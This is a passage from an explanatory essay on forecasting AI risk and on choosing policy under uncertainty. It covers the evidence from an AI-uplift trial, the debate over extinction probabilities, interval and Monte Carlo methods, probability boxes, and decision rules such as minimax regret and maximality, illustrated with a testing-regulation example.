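The 27% forecast was clearly too high. If the true rate were 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen less than once in a million trials. The 12% forecast for the internet group may have missed only by chance, because at that rate five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about once in eleven trials.

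Other results from the trial are more favorable to the models. Of the people with access to them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The group with access also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the uplift for a typical task at about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main measure. They also say their results may not be a good guide to the worst case, since the models date from mid-2025 and more skilled users might get more out of them.

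FRI also asked about something closer to *s*: the chance that people, by accident or on purpose, would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count only 26 of the 65 lowered them, while 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

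The forecasters also considered a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial, with success rates of 5% using the internet and 25% using newer models. In that scenario, their median estimate of outbreak risk for 2028 was 0.7%, up from 0.3%. For a trillion-dollar outbreak, this increase adds $4 billion to the expected loss. Mandatory testing was assumed to cost a quarter of that in the invented example, although it would prevent only part of the added loss. The result of such a trial could therefore change the policy choice, even though the forecasters expected outbreak risk to rise much less than laboratory skill.

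They expect a much lower success rate from a real repeat. Their median forecast for novices with language models is 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts runs only from 6% to 7.5%, but with four successes among 77 people, the rate for mid-2025 models could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The forecasters agree with each other much more closely than the evidence warrants, probably because they have all seen the same result.

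### Benchmarks and practical effects

Experts have underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, and in the Active Site trial they overestimated how much it would help people do something difficult. An analyst therefore can't correct expert estimates about AI by raising or lowering them all. The evidence for the overestimate is weaker, because it comes from one trial with nine successes in total, while several surveys and benchmarks show the underestimate.

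The two errors are consistent with each other. Biology benchmarks often consist of questions that experts wrote in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. In the trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The tournament's errors about climate technology may be similar, since a promising method has no effect until somebody builds and runs the equipment.

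People also disagree about what benchmarks mean. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that this wasn't inevitable, since someone may expect rapid progress on benchmarks but still think human-level AI is decades away because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. In a tree, it helps to use separate nodes for the benchmark score and its practical effect. Otherwise an engineer who expects high scores may implicitly assume a high chance of harm.

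### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to ignore estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They don't object to researchers making such estimates, and they accept that companies may find them useful. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to them. If it bans companies from publishing models that anyone can download and modify, it needs evidence those companies could accept, and a forecaster's estimate has no authority by itself.

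Extinction from AI has no reference class, or set of past cases similar enough to base an estimate on. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't learn from any of these whether someone will build a superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

A good theory can make it possible to estimate the chance of an event that has few or no precedents. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have records of thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't settle whether people would lose control of such an AI.

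Without cases or a theory, a forecaster has only personal judgment to offer. People might still trust that judgment if the forecaster has a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show who is right about very rare events. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knows them all exactly would score almost the same as one who also knows them but never gives a figure below 0.01. Their forecasts would differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the difference in their scores would be tiny.

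With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the average difference in score is around ε². With the Brier score, which squares the distance between forecast and outcome, it is around ε³. The effect of luck on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, you would need about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts with the logarithmic score and about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score.

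Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most errors are overestimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to lean high. AI researchers often chose their field because they think AI will change the world, and forecasters are more likely than most people to know people who worry about AI risk. These suspicions are reasonable, but Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why people might underestimate the risk. They say that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

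Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors are dangerous because, with billions of lives at stake, even a guess of 1% could justify stopping AI development.

### Which replies work

Narayanan and Kapoor object that little evidence supports these particular numbers. They largely agree that people can sensibly give a probability to a unique event, so defending that practice does not answer their objection.

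The scoring argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes a broad mix of questions, hardly any of them about rare events. Suppose the cautious forecaster answers 500 unrelated questions about events whose true probability is one in a million, and says 1% every time. If 1% were right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could expose the mistake, but they would show only that the forecaster overestimates those kinds of event. Someone who misjudges the risk of a dam failure may or may not misjudge the risk from AI, so the missing reference class remains a problem.

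A reader of the essay objects that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would make things worse, as they also claim. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. This seems right, because a government also needs reasons to leave things as they are.

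Another reader thinks the whole approach is useless because there is no baseline. We can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them, but it is hard to imagine advanced AI without any work on making it controllable, because companies do that work as part of making a product. This is a good objection to a single "probability of doom", but a weaker one to a decision tree, which needs only the risk under each option, including the present rules.

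Forecasters can earn trust by making predictions that people can check. This works well for short-term conditional questions, which ask what will happen within a few years if something else is true. In the Active Site forecasts, for example, forecasters predicted what would happen with and without language models. People were randomly assigned to one situation or the other, and within months everyone could see how wrong the forecasts were. A government could do something similar by asking experts how many serious breaches auditors will find, and then auditing a random half of the companies first.

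Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this general kind. They think someone with a good record of predicting AI milestones will probably predict the next ones well, and they would like more forecasts of economic and social effects. They warn that a question's definitions can make a forecast misleading. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the aggregate forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 was 96%, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count because both models had already been released.

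Conditional forecasts have limits even in the short term. Most policies can't be assigned at random, so usually only one branch happens and only the forecast for that branch can be scored. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which could make it easy to ask about many policies at once. But in a test by FRI about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. And if a forecaster expects more harm in worlds with a strict law, the law may not be the cause of that harm.

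Extinction forecasts can't be scored in the same way. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, another year of survival provides little evidence about whether 0.38% or 3% by 2100 was the better estimate. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. In the spring of 2026, FRI's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. By 2030 it may be clear how fast AI is progressing, but it will still be impossible to tell whether 10% was a good estimate.

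Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who run forecasting tournaments, describe them in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. One remedy is to ask about smaller disasters that might come sooner. FRI's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. A government could learn something from that forecast within five years, but it would still have to judge how often a disaster that kills 50 people leads to one that kills everyone.

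## Carrying ranges through the tree

Once every branch of the tree has a range, the analyst can work out a range for each option's expected loss. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which does ordinary sums with a lower and an upper value in place of each number. In the testing example, the expected loss is 1,000 × *p* × *r* × *s* plus the option's cost. It rises whenever *p*, *r* or *s* rises, so the lowest result uses the three lowest values and the highest result uses the three highest. For voluntary testing, that gives 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.2 and 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 24. In billions of dollars:

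| Option | Lowest expected loss | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 0.2 | 24 |
| Mandatory testing | 1.05 | 13 |
| Halt | 10 | 11.5 |

These figures depend only on the experts' limits and the shape of the tree. But the ranges are very wide. The highest figure for voluntary testing is 120 times the lowest, although no single input varies by more than a factor of ten. All three ranges also overlap, so a minister who sees only this table may conclude that the analysis doesn't distinguish between the options.

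### Comparing options within one future

That conclusion would be premature, because the table mixes costs from different futures. A future is one combination of values for all the uncertain quantities. The cost of 24 for voluntary testing comes from a future where models are often dangerous and releases often end in disaster, while the cost of 1.05 for mandatory testing comes from a future where neither is true. The government will face only one future, and *p* and *s* will be the same in it whichever policy it picks.

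Suppose new research narrows the ranges. Now *p* is between 0.1 and 0.3, *s* is between 0.05 and 0.1, and *r* is 0.6 to 0.8 under voluntary testing and 0.1 to 0.3 under mandatory testing. The expected loss is 3 to 24 for voluntary testing and 1.5 to 10 for mandatory testing, so the ranges still overlap. But in any one future, mandatory testing is better by

1,000 × *p* × *s* × (*r* if voluntary − *r* if mandatory) − 1

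Its smallest possible value is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5. Mandatory testing is therefore better in every future, by between $0.5 billion and $20 billion.

Subtracting one range from the other gives a very different answer, from −7 to 22.5, because it wrongly lets *p* and *s* be high for one option and low for the other. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), a paper about software for calculating with uncertain numbers, describes the same problem. The expressions *ab* + *ac* and *a*(*b* + *c*) are equal in algebra, but interval arithmetic can give a wider range for the first because *a* appears in it twice. Rearranging the formula so that each uncertain quantity appears only once, as in the formula above, avoids the problem.

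With the original, wider ranges, the advantage of mandatory testing runs from −1 to 20. It is −1 when *r* is 0.4 under both policies, because the law then costs a billion dollars and has no effect. Mandatory testing is no longer better for every value in the ranges, so the choice depends partly on which decision rule the government uses.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Interval arithmetic finds the extremes but doesn't show how likely they are. Monte Carlo simulation does, provided the analyst is willing to turn each range into a probability distribution. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates every option's expected loss with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then looks at each option's average expected loss and how often it has the lowest loss. If every option gets the same *p* and *s* in each draw, the options are compared under the same conditions.

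When experts have given only a range, analysts often use a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely. With independent uniform distributions on the original ranges, the average expected loss is 5.8 for voluntary testing, 3.4 for mandatory testing and 10.2 for a halt. Mandatory testing has clearly the lowest average, but the averages don't show that voluntary testing does better than mandatory testing in about 18% of the draws and that a halt is the best option in about 0.3% of them.

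They also hide how much the uniform distributions added. No expert said that an *s* of 9% was as likely as an *s* of 2%. Multiplying three uniform inputs makes extreme results rare, because all three inputs must be extreme at once. In the simulation, voluntary testing has only about a 1 in 400 chance of an expected loss above 20, though none of the experts called the upper ends of their ranges unlikely. Iskandar (2020), in *Probability bound analysis*, found the same effect in a model of patients moving between states of health, where he had only a minimum and a maximum for two of the inputs. With uniform distributions, the results bunched together and very high values almost vanished, which he considers dangerous if high values are the bad ones.

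The analyst could also express ignorance by making *p* and *s* uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that *s* is as likely to lie between 1% and 3.2% as between 3.2% and 10%. The average expected loss is then 3.3 for voluntary testing and 2.4 for mandatory testing. Mandatory testing still has the lower loss, but its advantage shrinks from 2.4 to 0.9. Running the simulation for longer won't show which distribution is right, since extra draws only estimate more precisely what the assumptions imply.

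Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest that Monte Carlo simulation can compensate for a lack of data about AI, though they warn that numerical methods are only as valid as their assumptions. This still seems too generous, because the method carries uncertainty through a calculation very well but can't supply information missing from its inputs.

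### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, specifies more than a bare range but less than a full distribution. For every value, it gives the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is no greater than that value. On a graph, these form two rising curves, and the unknown distribution lies between them. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, show that p-boxes are closely related to the Belief and Plausibility that CSET illustrated with the half-seen die. The lower curve can be read as a running total of Belief and the upper as a running total of Plausibility.

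Suppose the biosecurity specialist says that *s* is between 1% and 10% and is as likely to be below 3% as above it. An analyst can use this to bound the average of *s* without inventing a probability distribution. Half the probability lies between 1% and 3%, and the other half between 3% and 10%. The average is lowest if each half sits at its lower end, which gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%, and highest if each half sits at its upper end, which gives 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.5%.

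With *p* and *r* at the midpoints of their original ranges and only the range of 1% to 10% for *s*, the advantage of mandatory testing runs from −0.4 to 5.1. Once the specialist has added the middle value, it runs from 0.2 to 3.0. That one extra question settles the comparison for these values of *p* and *r*, because mandatory testing now has the lower expected loss under every distribution that fits what the specialist said.

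A p-box can also show that a confident result came from the choice of distribution. Iskandar reanalysed a study of computer-assisted knee replacement in which seven inputs were poorly known. With precise distributions over the study's own ranges, the new technique was always worth its cost by the usual British standard of £30,000 per year of healthy life, but replacing those distributions with p-boxes over the same ranges left a small possibility that it wasn't. When he made the ranges ten times wider, the possible net loss reached at least £600,000. The study's conclusion therefore depended on narrow ranges that had little evidence behind them, and p-boxes built on those ranges could only partly show this.

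P-boxes take a lot of computing. The usual method cuts each input's probability scale into slices and finds the best and worst result for every combination of slices. With 20 inputs and five slices each, there are about 95 trillion combinations. The method is therefore practical for a tree with three or four uncertain inputs but not for a large network.

### When the inputs depend on each other

The simulation drew *p* and *s* independently, but both may be high if AI is more dangerous than people think. The table gives results for the same uniform distributions when *p* and *s* rise together perfectly and when one always falls as the other rises.

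| Relation between *p* and *s* | Average loss, voluntary | Average loss, mandatory | Chance that *p* × *s* is above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One falls as the other rises | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0% |
| Independent | 5.8 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Both rise together | 6.9 | 3.9 | 21% |

The averages move only a little and the ranking stays the same, but the chance of a very dangerous future rises from zero to one in five. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, warn that some analysts ignore small correlations because they hardly affect averages, even though people who study risk usually care most about the extremes. Analysts also often assume independence when they lack evidence about dependence, but that lack of evidence doesn't justify the assumption. According to Touzet and colleagues, published estimates of AI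 risk tend to overlook dependence between probabilities.

Simulation software can give two inputs a chosen correlation, but Ferson and colleagues point out that infinitely many patterns of dependence share that correlation, and that the software picks one without notifying the user. Two inputs might be unrelated most of the time and move together only in the worst cases, which a single correlation can't express. Trying every correlation from −1 to +1 therefore still gives too narrow a range of results.

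The alternative is to calculate limits that hold under any dependence. Take two safeguards that fail with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. If their failures are independent, both fail together 6.4% of the time. If one trick defeats both, so that the stronger safeguard fails only when the weaker one does, both fail 22% of the time. If they never fail together, the probability is zero. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event, such as a fire or a flood, disables several parts of a plant that were supposed to back each other up.

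Sometimes these limits are too wide to be useful. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) calculates the chance that a pressure tank meets a requirement that its probability of failure be at most 1 in 10,000. That chance is between 88% and 100% under some assumptions about dependence, but between 0% and 100% with no such assumptions.

In other cases, dependence matters less than the ranges themselves. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, studied a country that tests some animals in an imported herd for disease. Two inputs, the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, were very uncertain. With precise distributions for all inputs, the median expected loss was about 1.4 million. With p-boxes for the two uncertain inputs, the median could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.9 million, and the probability of a loss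 above 3 million was between 0 and 48%. When he stopped assuming that these two inputs were independent of the test's accuracy, the 48% rose to 53%. Iskandar stresses the effect of dependence, but in this example switching to p-boxes had a much larger effect.

Knowing about dependence can also narrow a result. In the testing example, *r* is probably linked across the options, because reckless developers would cause more bad releases under either kind of testing. If *r* under mandatory testing rises in step with *r* under voluntary testing, the gap between them stays between 0.3 and 0.4 instead of ranging from 0 to 0.7. The advantage of mandatory testing then ranges from −0.85 to 11 instead of from −1 to 20. It therefore makes sense to ask the former regulator directly about the gap as well as about each *r*.

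### Break-even probabilities

An analyst can also turn the calculation around and ask how high a probability would have to be to change the choice. The break-even probability is the one at which two options have equal expected loss. At the midpoints of *r*, which are 0.6 for voluntary and 0.25 for mandatory testing, the two options tie when

1,000 × *p* × *s* × 0.6 = 1,000 × *p* × *s* × 0.25 + 1

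This gives *p* × *s* = 1 / 350, or about 0.29%. Above that, mandatory testing is better. Here *p* × *s* is the chance that a new model has the dangerous capability and would cause severe harm if its developer released it without adequate safeguards. The same calculation works for the other pairs of options, with *r* at 0.025 for a halt:

| Comparison | Value of *p* × *s* above which the stricter option is better |
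|---|---|
| Mandatory instead of voluntary testing | 0.29% |
| Halt instead of voluntary testing | 1.7% |
| Halt instead of mandatory testing | 4.0% |

Under the experts' ranges, *p* × *s* is between 0.05% and 3%, so mandatory testing could be better or worse than voluntary testing. A halt can't be better than mandatory testing unless *r* is some distance from its midpoints.

Experts don't have to agree on a probability as long as their estimates are all on the same side of the break-even value. Here that value is 0.29%, so a disagreement between 0.5% and 3% doesn't affect the choice between voluntary and mandatory testing, but a smaller one between 0.2% and 0.4% does. Judging whether a probability is above 0.29% is also much easier than estimating it, although even that judgment may be hard for something as poorly understood as *s*. RAND has used break-even probabilities to compare AI policies.

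A break-even probability is only as certain as the other numbers in the formula. If testing costs 3 billion dollars instead of 1 billion, the break-even probability rises from 0.29% to 0.86%. If mandatory testing narrows the gap in *r* to 0.1, it rises to 1%, and if the tests make no difference, there is no break-even probability. It is more honest to report several of these figures, because a reader who sees only "0.29%" may take it for a fact about AI.

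### Finding the input that decides the ranking

Sensitivity analysis looks for the inputs that most affect the result. The simplest version starts with every input at its midpoint, then moves one input at a time to each end of its range. At the midpoints, mandatory testing is better than voluntary testing by $2.4 billion. The table shows how each move changes that advantage.

| Input | Advantage at its lowest value | Advantage at its highest value |
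|---|---|---|
| *s* (0.01 to 0.10) | −0.4 | 5.1 |
| *p* (0.05 to 0.30) | −0.04 | 4.8 |
| *r*, voluntary (0.4 to 0.8) | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| *r*, mandatory (0.1 to 0.4) | 3.8 | 0.9 |

All four inputs change the size of the advantage by billions, but only *p* and *s* can reverse the ranking, and *p* does so only at the very bottom of its range. So *s* is the input to investigate first for this choice, although it is also one of the hardest to estimate.

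Varying inputs separately can miss important combinations. When inputs move one at a time, a halt never beats mandatory testing. But if *p* is 0.30, *s* is 0.10, mandatory testing leaves *r* at 0.4 and a halt brings it to zero, the expected loss is 13 with mandatory testing and 10 with a halt. Someone who favours a halt may accept these values, believing that AI is very dangerous and that companies will get round the tests. The analyst should therefore also move several inputs together, especially in the combinations that each side of the debate believes in.

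Some inputs that determine a ranking have no range. The example fixes the loss at 1,000. If the loss were 100 (still a hundred billion dollars), the break-even value of *p* × *s* for mandatory testing would be 2.9%, close to the top of the experts' range, and voluntary testing would usually be better.

Other inputs are value judgments. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) gives an example from climate economics. A well-known model multiplies the weight of people's well-being by 0.985 for each year into the future. The economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for 0.999, which leaves 90% of the weight after a century instead of 22% and makes the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon significantly higher. Measurements can't settle which number is right, so if a ranking depends on such a number, the analyst should show the result for both values and leave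 the choice to people who answer to voters.

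## Choosing when the ranges overlap

In the testing example, the three options' ranges of expected loss overlap, so a government needs a decision rule to choose between them. Reasonable rules lead to different choices, and each option is best under at least one rule in the table (figures in billions of dollars).

| Rule | Voluntary | Mandatory | Halt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst case | 24 | 13 | 11.5 | Halt |
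| Lowest best case | 0.2 | 1.05 | 10 | Voluntary testing |
| Lowest average, with uniform distributions | 5.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 | Mandatory testing |
| Smallest maximum regret | 20 | 3 | 9.8 | Mandatory testing |

### Rules that name a winner

Under the worst-case rule, the government looks only at each option's highest expected loss and chooses the option for which it is smallest. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, likens this to a game against nature, in which nature picks whichever allowed probability hurts the player most. The comparison makes some sense for *s*, since a terrorist group would look for the most damaging use of a model. It makes less sense for *p*, because nobody sets the chance of a dangerous capability in order to hurt the government.

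The rule can also be expensive. In the example, the government spends $10 billion on the halt in every future to reduce the worst case from $13 billion to $11.5 billion. If the halt cost $12 billion instead, its worst case would be $13.5 billion and the government would choose mandatory testing. The result therefore depends on a small difference between the upper limits, which experts find especially hard to judge.

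The best-case rule has the opposite fault, because a government that uses it plans only for the future in which AI is fairly safe. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the two. The government chooses a degree of pessimism α between 0 and 1 and scores each option by

α × highest expected loss + (1 − α) × lowest expected loss

Mandatory testing has the lowest, and therefore best, score when α is between about 0.07 and about 0.86. Voluntary testing scores lowest below that range, and a halt scores lowest above it. Disagreements about α therefore affect the choice here only when someone's attitude is extreme.

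Averaging requires a probability distribution over the futures, which nobody gave. Mandatory testing at least wins with both distributions tried earlier.

Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Under the minimax regret rule, the analyst finds each option's largest regret across all the futures and recommends the option for which this is smallest. These three futures produce the figures of 20, 3 and 9.8:

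| Future | Voluntary | Mandatory | Halt | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI very dangerous, mandatory tests work well | 24 | 4 | 10 | Voluntary: 24 − 4 = 20 |
| AI very dangerous, mandatory tests work badly | 24 | 13 | 10 | Mandatory: 13 − 10 = 3 |
| AI fairly safe | 0.2 | 1.05 | 10.03 | Halt: 10.03 − 0.2 = 9.8 |

In both dangerous futures, *p* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.10, while *r* is 0.8 under voluntary testing and zero under a halt. Mandatory testing lowers *r* to 0.1 if the tests work well but only to 0.4 if they work badly. In the fairly safe future, *p* is 0.05, *s* is 0.01, and *r* is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 under the three options.

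Mandatory testing is never more than $3 billion worse than the best option, which makes it an attractive compromise. But minimax regret counts $10 billion wasted on an unnecessary halt the same as $10 billion of expected harm from a disaster. Someone who thinks a government's main duty is to prevent catastrophes may reject that comparison.

### Rules that only eliminate options

A more cautious approach is to eliminate the options that the ranges rule out and leave the final choice to the politicians. The crudest rule of this kind is interval dominance, which eliminates an option if its lowest expected loss is higher than another option's highest. Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, eliminates an option if another option beats it in every future. E-admissibility, the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, keeps an option only if it is the best in at least one future.

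In the testing example, none of the three rules eliminates any of the three options. Voluntary testing is best if AI is fairly safe, mandatory testing is best at the midpoints of the ranges, and a halt is best if AI is very dangerous and the tests work badly. The experts' ranges are not enough to narrow the choice, which may disappoint a minister.

Suppose new research lowers the upper limit of *s* from 0.10 to 0.05. The highest expected loss under mandatory testing falls to 7, while the expected loss under a halt is still at least 10. Mandatory testing now beats a halt in every future, so all three rules eliminate the halt. The worst-case rule switches to mandatory testing, since the worst-case losses are now 12, 7 and 10.75. Any upper limit below 0.075 is enough to eliminate the halt, and experts could agree on such a limit while still disagreeing about the value of *s*.

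Interval dominance fails to rule out some bad options. With the narrower inputs considered earlier, the ranges of expected loss for voluntary and mandatory testing still overlapped, so interval dominance keeps both. Maximality eliminates voluntary testing because mandatory testing was better in every future.

Troffaes gives an example that separates maximality from E-admissibility. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and a player chooses one of six bets, four of which matter here. One pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, one pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and one pays 2.35 whatever happens. The sure 2.35 never has the highest expected gain, because the bet on tails has a higher one when the chance of heads is below about 41%, and the bet that pays 3 or 2 does when it is above 35%. E-admissibility therefore eliminates the sure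 2.35. But no single bet beats it at every probability in the range, so it survives maximality, and it wins under the worst-case rule.

Maximality seems the better rule for governments. A compromise policy may do fairly well in every future without being the best in any, and a cautious government may have good reasons to want it. E-admissibility would remove such a policy before the government could consider it.

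### How people choose when probabilities are unknown

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, described a well-known problem for single probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You choose between winning a prize if the next ball drawn is red and winning the same prize if it is black. Most people choose red. Then you choose between winning the prize if the ball is red or yellow and winning it if the ball is black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow.

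No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely than black. But preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely than red, because yellow is in both options.

Ranges can explain the pattern. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so red has the better worst case. The chance of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while the chance of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3. People who choose this way are avoiding unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

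Several studies have found this aversion, but Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, note that economists still argue over whether it should guide policy. Doubting that it should is reasonable, since people also misjudge interest rates and governments don't build those mistakes into policy. Ellsberg's urn shows that ranges fit the way many people think, but it takes a separate argument to show that a government should choose that way.

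### The case for a single probability

Expected utility theory is still the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). It works like expected loss, except that it weighs outcomes by how much the chooser values them. It requires a single probability for each event.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even when the evidence is poor, because nobody can explain how a person with a range should act. He accepts that ranges are a natural response to poor evidence. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems absurd.

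His argument uses two bets on the same event, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A: lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it doesn't.

The bettor knows that both offers are coming, one right after the other, and learns nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone who assigns a single probability to rain will take at least one of them, since A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%.

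Now suppose the bettor's range for rain is 10% to 80%. The expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. Under maximality or E-admissibility, the bettor may refuse A and then refuse B, and so give up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

A ministry could do the same over two budget rounds. In spring it refuses to spend $10 million on protective equipment that would save $25 million if the next AI model is dangerous. In autumn it refuses to spend $10 million on training staff to use the model, which would save $25 million if the model isn't dangerous. No single probability of danger could justify both refusals, although each could be justified on its own.

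Elga considers several ways to repair the rules for ranges. The bettor could act on the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the bettor, and someone willing to accept an exact price has little reason to object to an exact probability. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow the bettor's range to between 60% and 80%, which would make B attractive. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would have to make people more confident of rain.

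The bettor could also plan to take B after refusing A, or treat refusing both bets as irrational even though refusing either one alone is acceptable. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She considers B on two occasions, once after refusing A and once without ever having been offered A. B has the same consequences for her both times, so Elga thinks refusing it can't be irrational on one occasion and acceptable on the other.

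### Replies to Elga

One of the rules, the worst-case rule, avoids the trap, as Elga accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A bettor who follows this rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. Refusing A would lead to refusing B as well, for a gain of zero. After taking A, the bettor would also take B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone might have a negative expected gain.

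But when choices come in sequence, the worst-case rule can require people to pay to avoid information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and gives the bettor bet B if it lands heads and bet A if it lands tails. If the bettor has to decide before the toss, the chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the chance of rain, so the expected gain is $2.50 and the bettor accepts. If the bettor sees the result first, the offer is either A or B alone. Each has a negative worst-case expected gain, so the bettor refuses and gains nothing. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to $2.50 not to see the coin, although it reveals nothing about the weather. A ministry that followed the same rule could have a reason to avoid a relevant test result.

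Other philosophers defend the looser rules. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, they think a rule can allow someone to refuse both bets without being a bad rule. The encyclopedia article adds that ranges could still accurately describe what the evidence supports even if every decision rule for them had flaws. Similarly, people who struggle to compare goods such as health and freedom may make inconsistent sequences of choices, but that doesn't prove that the goods have an exact exchange rate.

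Elga's example gives governments a good reason to put related decisions in one decision tree. If the ministry considers the equipment and the training together, it will see that buying both saves $5 million for certain, so maximality rules out buying neither. The objection about Sally is weaker for governments than for individuals, because a government usually has reasons to keep to a plan, such as the suppliers and other ministries that rely on it. A government can still miss a certain saving when related decisions reach different departments in different years and nobody considers them together.

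Ranges can also stay wide as evidence comes in. If the range for some danger is 0 to 100%, it will still be 0 to 100% after any test that isn't conclusive, because inconclusive evidence can't change a probability of exactly zero or one. If the range is 1% to 50%, a test result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't raises the limits to about 9% and 91%. The government has learned that the danger is more likely than it thought, but its range is now wider. Waiting for the range to narrow may therefore delay a decision for a long time.

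### Good enough in most futures

Many analysts of deep uncertainty recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest set of futures. *What Makes A Good Decision? (2011)* proposes it as an alternative to maximising expected value when nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities.

To apply this rule to the example, someone has to decide what expected loss is acceptable. For three possible limits, the table shows the share of futures in which each option stays within the limit, using the same uniform distributions as the earlier simulation.

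| Highest acceptable expected loss | Voluntary | Mandatory | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
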